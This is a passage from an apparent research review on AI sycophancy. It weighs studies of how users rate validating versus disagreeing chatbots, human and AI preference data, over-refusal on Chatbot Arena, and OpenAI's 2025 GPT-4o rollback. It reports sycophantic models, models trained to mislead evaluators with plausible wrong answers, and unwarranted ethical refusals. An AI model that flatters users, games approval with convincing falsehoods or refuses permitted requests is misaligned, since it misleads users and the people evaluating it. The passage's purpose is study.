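Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred validating chatbots to disagreeable ones, and saw the validating ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This looks like a penalty without a bonus, which fits the research on naive realism, but the way bias was measured makes that result more likely. A chatbot can't be less biased than unbiased, so someone who expects a chatbot to be fair can't rate it as better than expected.

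People saw no such difference in objectivity in the experiments on personal quarrels that Stanford described, possibly because those quarrels weren't political. A chatbot that argues against someone's view on guns seems to have taken the opposing political side, but there is no obvious side to take when it criticises how someone treated a roommate.

The chatbot without instructions didn't significantly increase how extreme people's attitudes were, which Iyer takes as a sign that the default model wasn't sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's default, by contrast, earned ratings much like those of their sycophantic assistants. The two results could both be right, since they concern different measures and different models. But they show that using a default as the neutral point is risky, because a company can change its default with any update, and two experiments that both call it "the baseline" may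 be using defaults that behave differently.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated facts from validation. Some chatbots supplied facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed. The change in attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, and the enjoyment came from validation. If the same holds outside politics, the meal-box user enjoys the flattering reply because it approves of her, and an assistant might preserve some of that enjoyment while still giving her the $34 figure, for instance by approving of her market research but not her price.

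### How the neutral point changes the answer

The table keeps Naveed and Fain's satisfaction ratings the same and changes only which assistant counts as neutral. This shows how much the penalty and bonus depend on that choice. The bonus listed is for the strongly sycophantic assistant.

| What counts as neutral | Penalty for disagreement | Bonus for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The default assistant | 0.64 | −0.12 |
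| An imagined assistant rated halfway between the default and the accuracy-first one | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| The accuracy-first assistant | Not measured | 0.52 |

The top row, which is the published comparison, shows only a penalty. The bottom row shows only a bonus, a defensible reading because the accuracy-first assistant's 54.8% agreement rate was the closest to 50%. For satisfaction, the penalty exceeds the bonus only if people would rate a truly neutral assistant at least 0.26 points above the accuracy-first one. The experiment didn't include a neutral assistant, so nobody knows whether they would.

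Agreeing with users 50% of the time doesn't make an assistant neutral, either. An assistant that praises half of all business plans and condemns the other half never gives a neutral reply. The accuracy-first assistant seems to have challenged users in this way. It was told to point out flawed assumptions even when nobody asked, and people became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the default. It probably belongs below the neutral point, and the default above it.

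Ibrahim and colleagues deleted validating language, which removed the lean toward agreement that Naveed and Fain left in. This lowers N, so the penalty shrinks and the bonus becomes visible. Both sets of results can therefore be correct, even if people in the two studies felt the same way about agreement and disagreement.

Deletion may also push N too low. Someone who describes a painful break-up and gets a list of considerations with no sympathy might find the reply cold. Shared instructions on tone can't fully prevent this, since sympathy and validation often come in the same sentence. The measured bonus would then include some relief at not being treated coldly. The opposite error is possible if people take neutrality as approval, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did. N would then include part of the bonus, and the measured bonus would be too small.

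The neutral point doesn't explain everything. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* tested a chatbot that was actually balanced rather than just a default, and people trusted it more than chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. By the formulas above, the penalty was 0.93 points and the bonus was −0.32, meaning that agreement also lowered trust. Sun and Wang similarly found that a friendly chatbot seemed more authentic when it stayed balanced.

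Those two studies measured trust or authenticity in conversations about public questions. The studies that found a bonus mostly measured whether people felt understood and supported while discussing their own lives. A balanced assistant may do well when people want to think about an issue and badly when they want someone on their side. If that is right, an assistant has no single neutral point, and the same user could penalise disagreement about self-driving cars yet mainly reward agreement about her marriage.

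### An experiment that could decide it

A better test would have people submit something of their own, such as a business plan, and randomly vary only the verdict. Every reply would list the same facts in the same order and tone, then end with approval, disapproval or no verdict. The researchers would use only plans that divide a panel of experts about evenly, so that neither verdict is clearly wrong. Otherwise, they would also be measuring the reward for accuracy. They would have to leave out the plan that loses $4 on every box, because no competent expert would approve it.

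The approving and disapproving verdicts would also have to be equally strong. Separate raters could check this, as they do in studies of good and bad traits. With mild and strong versions of each verdict, the researchers could plot ratings against the strength of approval. Negativity bias predicts a line that rises steeply up to the neutral point and more gently after it. If the line is equally steep on both sides, the penalty and the bonus are equal. If it flattens only at strong approval, people want some agreement but not flattery.

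The experiment should use several neutral replies so that the result doesn't depend on just one. One could set out considerations on both sides, another could summarise the plan, and a third could ask the user about her assumptions. Participants would report whether they thought the assistant approved of their plan, disapproved of it or had taken no position. A reply that half of them read as quiet approval isn't neutral. If the versions get similar ratings, the neutral point is fairly secure. If their ratings differ by half a point, the experiment can't support a claim about an asymmetry smaller than that.

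The rating scale needs room at the top. A scale from 0 to 100, with "about what I expected" in the middle, would work better than a five-point satisfaction question that most people answer with a 4 or a 5. Participants should also compare replies in pairs and rank all three kinds, to capture what first choices leave out.

The simplest version of this experiment, with one rating per person, would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty 0.2 standard deviations larger than the bonus at the usual level of significance. Half of them would be in the neutral group because N counts twice. A plain comparison of approval with disapproval could detect a gap of the same size with about 800 participants. Naveed and Fain had roughly 50 people per assistant. With groups that small and one rating per person, a study would reliably detect an asymmetry only if it were almost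 a full standard deviation or larger, though their three ratings per person would have helped somewhat.

The most useful addition would be to control what people are used to. Someone who has spent a year with an assistant that praises everything may take a reply without a verdict as criticism, so what feels neutral to her could already be well on the side of agreement. Before the test, the researchers could randomly assign participants to use either a balanced assistant or an agreeable one for several weeks. If the people used to agreement then mark down even the neutral replies, some of their apparent dislike of disagreement is a reaction to losing the praise they expected. Companies could reduce that part of the penalty by making their assistants less flattering, although ratings would probably fall for a while after the change.

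## How much credit accuracy earns

The third premise is that users reward an assistant less for being accurate than they punish it for disagreeing. People do reward competence when they can see it, and in one direct comparison it raised trust far more than warmth did. But users often can't tell whether a reply is right, and in other experiments they thought as highly of assistants that misled them as of assistants that didn't.

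### Competence against warmth

The comparison comes from *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, varying the two independently. Each of the 58 participants had 18 short chats with it, two for each of the nine combinations. The chats were about biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships. After every second chat, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales, including one for how much they trusted it.

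Going from minimal to medium competence raised trust by 1.97 points, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.54. Going from medium to maximal added only 0.34 for competence and about 0.06 for warmth, and the warmth gain could easily be due to chance. Competence therefore mattered more than warmth, and for both, most of the gain came from moving from minimal to medium.

The steps were not equally large, however. Participants also rated how competent and warm each version seemed, and they did not rate the maximally competent chatbot as much more competent than the medium one. The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing the change in trust by the change in the perceived trait.

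| Step | Change in the perceived trait | Change in trust | Trust gained per point of the perceived trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | 2.47 | 1.97 | 0.80 |
| Competence, medium to maximal | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | 1.75 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | 1.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

After this adjustment, most of the flattening for competence disappears. Each added point of perceived competence raised trust nearly as much at the top of the range as at the bottom, but instructing the chatbot to be maximally competent raised perceived competence by only half a point. The chatbot's replies were limited to eight sentences, which left little room to show expertise, and students asking about biology may not recognise an excellent answer. The flattening for warmth remains. Participants noticed that the warmest version was friendlier but did not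 trust it more, which is consistent with a penalty for coldness and hardly any bonus for warmth.

Disagreeing with people lowered trust in the accuracy-first assistant in Naveed and Fain's study by 0.52 points on a five-point scale, or 13% of the scale's range. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, the gain from minimal to medium competence was 33% of the scale's range, and the gain from medium to maximal was about 6%. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. Taken at face value, though, the results suggest that an incompetent assistant could start disagreeing with people and still gain trust if it also became decent, while an assistant that was already decent, as most commercial ones are, would lose trust even if it became excellent.

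The research on colleagues suggests that competence hardly counts once people dislike someone. Kadambi et al. found no sign of this with chatbots. Competence raised trust by about the same amount whether the chatbot was cold or warm. But the cold chatbot was minimally warm rather than rude, so it may not have annoyed anyone enough for the idea to apply.

A bigger limitation is that a chatbot can seem competent without being accurate. The chatbot's instructions described competence as intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence, without mentioning truth, so a confident wrong answer might have scored well. The chatbot also wasn't instructed to contradict anyone. The experiment shows that people reward an assistant for seeming able, but not whether they reward it for being right when they themselves are wrong.

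### When people see a machine fail

People also punish incompetence, and they seem to punish it more in machines than in other people. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make equivalent mistakes, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) summarises this work and a later meta-analysis by Jussupow and colleagues, which found that a single visible failure damaged trust disproportionately. The aversion was strongest when the alternative to the machine was an expert or someone close to the user.

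Studies of robots have found that the timing of a mistake also matters. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites Xu and Howard's finding that robots that made mistakes at the start of an interaction usually did not regain people's trust. Desai and colleagues found that trust fell further when a reliable robot began to fail than when a robot had been failing all along. People apparently compare a machine's performance with what they have come to expect of it.

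Algorithm aversion depends on seeing an algorithm fail, and people who haven't can be very willing to follow its advice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Whatever the assistant's style, most of the people who had approved the budget changed their minds. The most persuasive version had a neutral tone and didn't mention the person's background. But the assistant's arguments were invented opinions that nobody could check, and the study had no comparison with a human making the same case.

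Algorithm aversion leads users to punish an assistant's mistakes, but only the ones they notice. It therefore gives the assistant less reason to be accurate, and counts less against the third premise, than it first seems to. If the user with the meal-box plan wrongly believes her costs will fall as she grows, she won't notice the mistake when an assistant agrees with her, and she may think an assistant that corrects her is wrong.

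### Why a correct answer may earn nothing

Users could check who is right, but this takes effort, and they don't necessarily check the replies that need it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question and was wrong on three. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

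Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing opinions of chatbots than on anything about the answer itself. A person who never checks can't give a chatbot extra credit for the three answers it got right. Even those who checked didn't always learn the truth. Consulting another AI system was associated with more correct answers, but searching the web wasn't. People were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a warm chatbot. Participants earned ten pence per question whether or not they got it right, so people with more at stake might check more carefully.

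The benefit of a correct answer also tends to come after the rating, often by months, and few assistants ask for a second one.

Users also expect accuracy, so it doesn't impress them much. Manor and colleagues point out that people think of robots as practical machines built to do a job. A robot that does its job well only meets expectations, while one that pays attention to people exceeds them. The same is probably true of assistants, which people consult because they expect a correct answer. Getting one, like seeing an assistant succeed on an easy question, mostly confirms what they already assumed.

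### Good help that looked like bad help

If slow feedback were the main problem, people should reward accuracy when they can see its results within minutes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied such a task by giving 24 novice undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair. Most of the students had taken one introductory course. Each program had four planted errors, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots received the same analysis of the student's misconceptions, but the sycophantic one had instructions to support the student's beliefs anyway.

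With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement a full repair would have brought. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When asked afterwards to compare them, half the students said they noticed no difference, and only seven described one related to sycophancy.

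The students could run their program and see its scores, and they reported more improvement, more engagement and more alternative ideas with the corrective chatbot, but they didn't give it much credit. Several blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's poor help. One thought it had done badly because the questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because nobody asked for any.

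In the sum from the first section, equal ratings mean that the credit for accuracy roughly matched the penalty for disagreement plus the bonus for agreement. All three could have been substantial, or all three could have been close to zero because the students hardly noticed how the chatbots differed. The corrective chatbot was also gentle, in one example calling an idea great before correcting it. The result counts somewhat against the third premise, since the more accurate assistant was rated no lower, but it was also about ten times as useful. With only 24 students, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in ratings in either direction.

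Accuracy can even lower a chatbot's rating. One student told the corrective chatbot that a program was not overfitting, meaning that it had not learned the quirks of its training data too closely. The chatbot correctly replied that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot low for reliability, still convinced that the chatbot had been wrong.

### Trusting an attentive robot that gets things wrong

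The students may have missed the sycophantic chatbot's errors, but people sometimes forgive errors they have plainly seen. Manor and colleagues had 80 students take turns with a robot dog searching an outdoor area for cubes, some of which carried symbols needed to decipher a code. For half the students, the dog reliably found useful cubes. For the other half, it found only one useful cube and otherwise found nothing or led them to useless ones. The dog was also either attentive or inattentive. When attentive, it followed the student around, danced when the student found a useful cube and hung its head when the student didn't. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

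The students then solved nine visual puzzles, and the dog recommended an answer to each by standing next to it. In every group, the dog was wrong on the same five puzzles. Students who had searched with an attentive but error-prone dog followed its wrong recommendations about as often as those who had searched with a competent one, and reported similar trust in its abilities. Trust fell sharply only when the dog had been both error-prone and inattentive. In interviews, 68% of students with the attentive, error-prone dog expressed high trust, as did about 70% of those with a competent dog and 30% of those with the inattentive, error-prone dog.

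The students knew that the attentive dog made mistakes. Those with an error-prone dog rated its competence at 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.0 for a competent one. But some excused the mistakes because they made similar ones themselves. Others took the dog's attentiveness as a sign of ability, reasoning that a machine able to sense their mood must be sophisticated.

This seems to conflict with the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, where warmth made up for only about a quarter of the trust lost to incompetence. However, the dog's failings were milder. They lowered its perceived competence by about 19% of the scale, while minimal competence lowered the chatbot's by 41%. The researchers had also told the students that the dog was still in training, which gave them a reason to forgive it, and each student met only one dog, so none could compare an error-prone dog with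 a better one. Friendly attention may therefore make up for occasional mistakes but not for general incompetence. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment also can't show that students trusted the attentive, error-prone dog exactly as much as the competent ones.

The dog never contradicted anyone. If the result carries over to assistants, it gives flattering replies a further advantage, because users who catch a mistake may mark down a friendly assistant less than a cold one.

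### Approval for wrong answers

People may not try very hard to judge accuracy in ordinary use, so an experiment that paid them to do so is informative. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on signals meant to imitate human approval, then had people judge the models' answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage several thousand words long. Ten programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The reading evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

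After training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Approval rose by 18 to 24 percentage points for answers that were wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
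|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading questions, people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. The models invented more plausible evidence for these answers and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that an evaluator had time to write.

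Wen and colleagues also trained models only on whether their answers were correct. The models gave more correct answers, but evaluators couldn't see the improvement, and their approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the models' explanations were no more convincing than before, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

Later work has weakened the claim about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the models had seen only the beginning of each passage. In 86–88% of cases, this excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the passage at all, so the models had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though they could still learn to sound right. The original paper's first author replied that the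 human judges in earlier research had not seen the full passage either. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with complete passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't rerun the human evaluation.

Training on human approval therefore doesn't inevitably favour persuasion over accuracy, and may improve accuracy when the scorer has the information to recognise it. The flaws in the code matter less to the finding about the evaluators, who approved many well-argued wrong answers despite having the full passage and a financial reason to get the answer right. The evaluators also had no stake in either answer, so the experiment involved no disagreement. A user who wants to believe a wrong answer would probably be easier to persuade.

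### What people say they want

People say they care about accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave, using PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, followed by a category for friendliness, kindness and support at 23%, and politeness at 22%. Some people wanted the truth even if it hurt or was unpopular. The researchers counted honesty as a separate category, and only 9% asked for it.

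Most people who asked for truthfulness wrote only a word or two about it, such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert consensus, and some wanted every side of an issue so they could decide for themselves. Many asked the model to admit when it was unsure. An assistant that tells a user she is wrong may satisfy one of these wishes but not another.

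*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI replies with the 29,347 ratings they gave to actual replies. Participants first rated the importance of factual, informative replies at 88.7 out of 100, almost level with helpfulness at 89.6. Each then sent one opening message to up to four models and scored every reply out of 100. Of the text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest link with the scores. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher, even after adjusting for which model wrote it.

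People may still have been honest about their priorities. Longer replies also seemed more factual to them, and may sometimes have been more informative. Participants who cared more about a quality, such as factuality, also gave relatively higher scores to models that other participants thought were strong in it. So people do reward the qualities they say they want, as far as they can perceive them. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the replies were true, so nobody knows how accurate participants' impressions of factuality were.

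Wanting the truth can even lead users to reward flattery, because a reply that agrees with someone's false belief looks accurate to her and one that corrects it looks mistaken. People who distrust agreement in general may still fail to notice it in practice. One of the students who worked with the two chatbots told Bo and colleagues, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude", but as a group the students liked the sycophantic chatbot just as much as the other.

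### Accuracy the user can and can't see

The first section's sum gave a correct disagreement a single credit for accuracy. In practice, each user gives credit only if she recognises that the assistant is right, and takes something off if she decides that it's wrong. The average credit for a correct disagreement is therefore

average credit = (share who think it is right × credit for being right) − (share who think it is wrong × penalty for being wrong)

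Suppose again that a neutral reply scores 5, disagreement lowers the score by 1.5 points and recognised accuracy raises it by 1.7. If every user sees that the assistant is right, it scores 5.2. If half of them see it and the rest can't tell, the average credit falls to 0.85 and the score to 4.35. If half see it, 30% can't tell, and 20% think the assistant is wrong and take off two more points, the score is 3.95. Even if nobody thinks it is wrong, about 88% of users would have to recognise that it is right for it to match a neutral reply.

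The formula treats the penalty for disagreeing and the penalty for being wrong as separate, but experiments usually measure them together. When participants mark down an assistant that contradicts them, some may dislike being contradicted and others may think it has made an error. Algorithm aversion would make the second group especially harsh. Their ratings would look like a penalty for disagreement, even though they meant to punish inaccuracy.

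A researcher could separate the two by using questions with definite answers and having an assistant correctly contradict every participant. Half the participants would see proof of the right answer before rating the reply, and the other half would rate it without that proof. The difference between the two groups' ratings would measure how much credit the assistant gains when people can see that it is right. If the informed group still rated the assistant below a neutral one, the third premise would hold even when people know the assistant is right. None of the experiments described so far has done this.

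How well a user can judge an answer's accuracy depends on the task. A programmer can run the code an assistant has corrected and find out within seconds whether it works. Someone who asks whether she was unfair to her sister may never learn whether the answer was right, and someone who asks about a medical symptom may learn too late. The third premise is therefore more likely to hold for personal advice than for programming, even if the same people do the rating.

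The reply about the meal boxes contains both kinds of accuracy. The user can subtract $34 from $30 herself and see that she will lose $4 on every box at today's prices. Her plan assumes that growth will bring the cost down, and she can't so easily check the reply's claim that it won't. She may therefore accept the arithmetic, reject the claim about growth, and rate the assistant as though it had misunderstood her business.

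## What comparison data and product feedback contain

The fourth premise is that users' reactions to disagreement get into the data that developers train on. Public datasets of human choices contain a preference for agreeable replies, but it is small, and the user was right in many of the cases that contribute to it. Two troubled OpenAI launches in 2025 suggest that users dislike both flattery and coldness, and that ratings can fail to reflect their dislike of flattery.

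### Raters and users

Some training data comes from hired annotators who read someone else's conversation with an assistant and pick the better reply. Some comes from crowdworkers who act as users, and some from real users who needed an answer.

Criticism should bother hired annotators least. Harsh feedback on a stranger's business plan doesn't threaten an annotator the way low scores threatened the students in Green and colleagues' experiment, and a reply that disagrees with the user contradicts the annotator only if she shares the user's belief.

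Raters who didn't write the prompt may still prefer a reply that endorses a mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may believe the same thing herself, or may know better but find the agreeing reply more supportive of the user. Hiring separate raters weakens only the first reason, and by less when the mistake is common. If a user states a false belief that one person in ten holds, only about a tenth of the annotators will share it, but if nine in ten hold it, separate raters hardly help.

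### Early evidence from crowdworkers

An early analysis of such data by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if the first reply had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworker's choice:

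chance of choosing the first reply = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here each φ is a feature, each α is the weight the model learned for it, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Each weight measures how much its feature mattered when the others were equal.

The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. But no feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs would have been chosen over an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time.

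Even that advantage isn't all sycophancy. GPT-4 had to judge which reply better matched the user's preferences, beliefs and biases, so a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian would count as a match. A reply that confirms a user's true belief would also count, although the statistical model partly adjusts for this by including truthfulness as a separate feature.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that argued persuasively for the misconception. To make the last kind as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

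The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive false reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The bare correction therefore seems to have lost mostly because it lacked an explanation. This is encouraging for the second meal-box assistant, which showed where the $4 came from.

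Crowdworkers compared only the explained corrections with the persuasive replies, and they couldn't look anything up. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues expected the crowdworkers' judgments to be more reliable because none of them was the user who had stated the misconception. The experiment therefore mostly shows how well people can tell a good argument from a bad one. A user who had just stated the misconception might have been less willing to accept the correction.

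### When agreement is appropriate

Newer work separates agreeing with people who are right from agreeing with people who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets at Meta. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers play the user. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, see replies from two models and vote for one. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries to capture a range of values.

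An AI grader rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 replies, it matched the majority of human judges about 92% of the time on whether the reply agreed inappropriately. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

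| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claim about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claim about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Sharma and colleagues found a similarly small advantage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues, who analyzed four datasets and found that preferred replies were significantly more sycophantic, though the differences were small.

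The last row is the most relevant to the fourth premise. When people were wrong about a moral or personal matter, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured the more agreeable reply, crowdworkers favoured it slightly, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. As the user's claim became more consequential, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Both differences between the datasets are what we would expect if criticism hurts more when the problem is the rater's own.

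These comparisons don't prove the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. For example, people who bring a moral question to Chatbot Arena may be testing the models rather than asking about their own lives. A direct test would show the same pairs of replies to both the people who wrote the questions and strangers.

If most of the preferred responses in a dataset agree with users because the users were mostly right, a reward model trained on it may learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the data.

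The published figures also combine the penalty for disagreement with the bonus for agreement. The researchers could separate the two with their existing data, since the midpoint of their scale is a neutral reply. If, for example, neutral replies beat challenging ones 70% of the time but validating replies beat neutral ones only 55% of the time, the penalty would be larger than the bonus. This assumes that the replies are otherwise similar in quality and that the challenges are as strong as the validation.

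### Judges that are not people

A developer may train on a model's judgments instead of people's, and models can choose flattering replies more often than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question they made two versions of a reply, one rewritten to be more sycophantic, and had three people judge each pair. The people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three commercial models judging the replies (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time.

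Four reward models trained on public preference data chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but they were poor at predicting when people would choose it. Their choices differed from the human majority's on about 41% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The human figure may also be low because the flattery was obvious. One reply about exercise, for example, praised the user's "insightful question" and called the benefits of exercise amazing. The participants were also judging flattery directed at someone else, which may have been easier to resist than flattery directed at them.

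Instructions for AI judges can introduce a preference for agreement that no human rater expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values because they were likely to cause this problem, including supportiveness and social harmony, and asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for them without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with these criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values.

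### Refusals on a public comparison site

Disagreement is hard to identify automatically, but refusals are easier. A refusal is usually unwelcome, so it gives some idea of how people vote when they don't get what they wanted, though it doesn't tell the user she is wrong. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and separate those made on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as having no access to today's gold price.

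| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals still did worse than technical ones when the competing reply was an ordinary answer, winning 4% of the time compared with 13%. Both leave the user without an answer, but an ethical refusal also implies that she shouldn't have asked, which could explain the difference. Another explanation is that users accept that a model can't look up a price, but think it could have answered a question it refused on ethical grounds.

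Voters gave refusals little credit for being justified. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when an automatic filter had flagged the request as harmful, and 7% when it had not. But 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds were ones the filter hadn't flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of those refusals were probably mistakes that voters had good reason to vote against.

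The way a model refuses also affects how users rate it. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more often, and that answers with an ethical caveat lost far fewer votes than refusals did. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) similarly found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations made people more satisfied with refusals, but people were still more satisfied with answers the AI had made up. This is evidence against the idea that users reward honesty, since an assistant can score lower for admitting it doesn't know the answer than for inventing one.

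Users can also react by leaving. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied chat logs in which the same model had refused some risky requests and answered others that were nearly identical. Because chance partly determines which reply a model gives, the comparison comes close to a randomised experiment. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, refusals made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them users seemed to stay longer after a refusal, apparently because they kept retrying the request.

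The same method could measure how much users penalize disagreement in ordinary use. A researcher would find nearly identical questions containing the same mistake, then compare what users did after the model corrected it with what they did after it did not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Public datasets show what raters prefer, but only a company knows which signals it trains on. OpenAI disclosed some of its signals after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, went wrong. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, improved the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

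Before launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had led the company to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the withdrawn model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and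 thanked everyone who had spoken up.

This is the most direct evidence for the fourth premise, because OpenAI added users' ratings to training and then concluded that they had probably made the model more sycophantic. But OpenAI blames a combination of changes and doesn't say how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't separate the penalty from the bonus. It notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a user might give one for a false answer or for a true one she didn't want to hear.

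The favourable test and the public complaints can both reflect what users thought, because a majority could have mildly preferred the new model while a minority strongly disliked it. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand disliked the new model enough to complain, that would be 500,000 people, but a test with 10,000 users would include about ten of them.

OpenAI's explanation is that it paid too much attention to short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, praise that pleases someone at first may annoy them by the end of the week. But in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic assistant. GPT-4o may have been more sycophantic than the study's assistant, or the people who complained about it may not have been typical users.

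OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each launch, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason not to release it, even when user tests look good. That last change would limit how much ratings influence a release, though ratings could still affect training.

### The GPT-5 launch of August 2025

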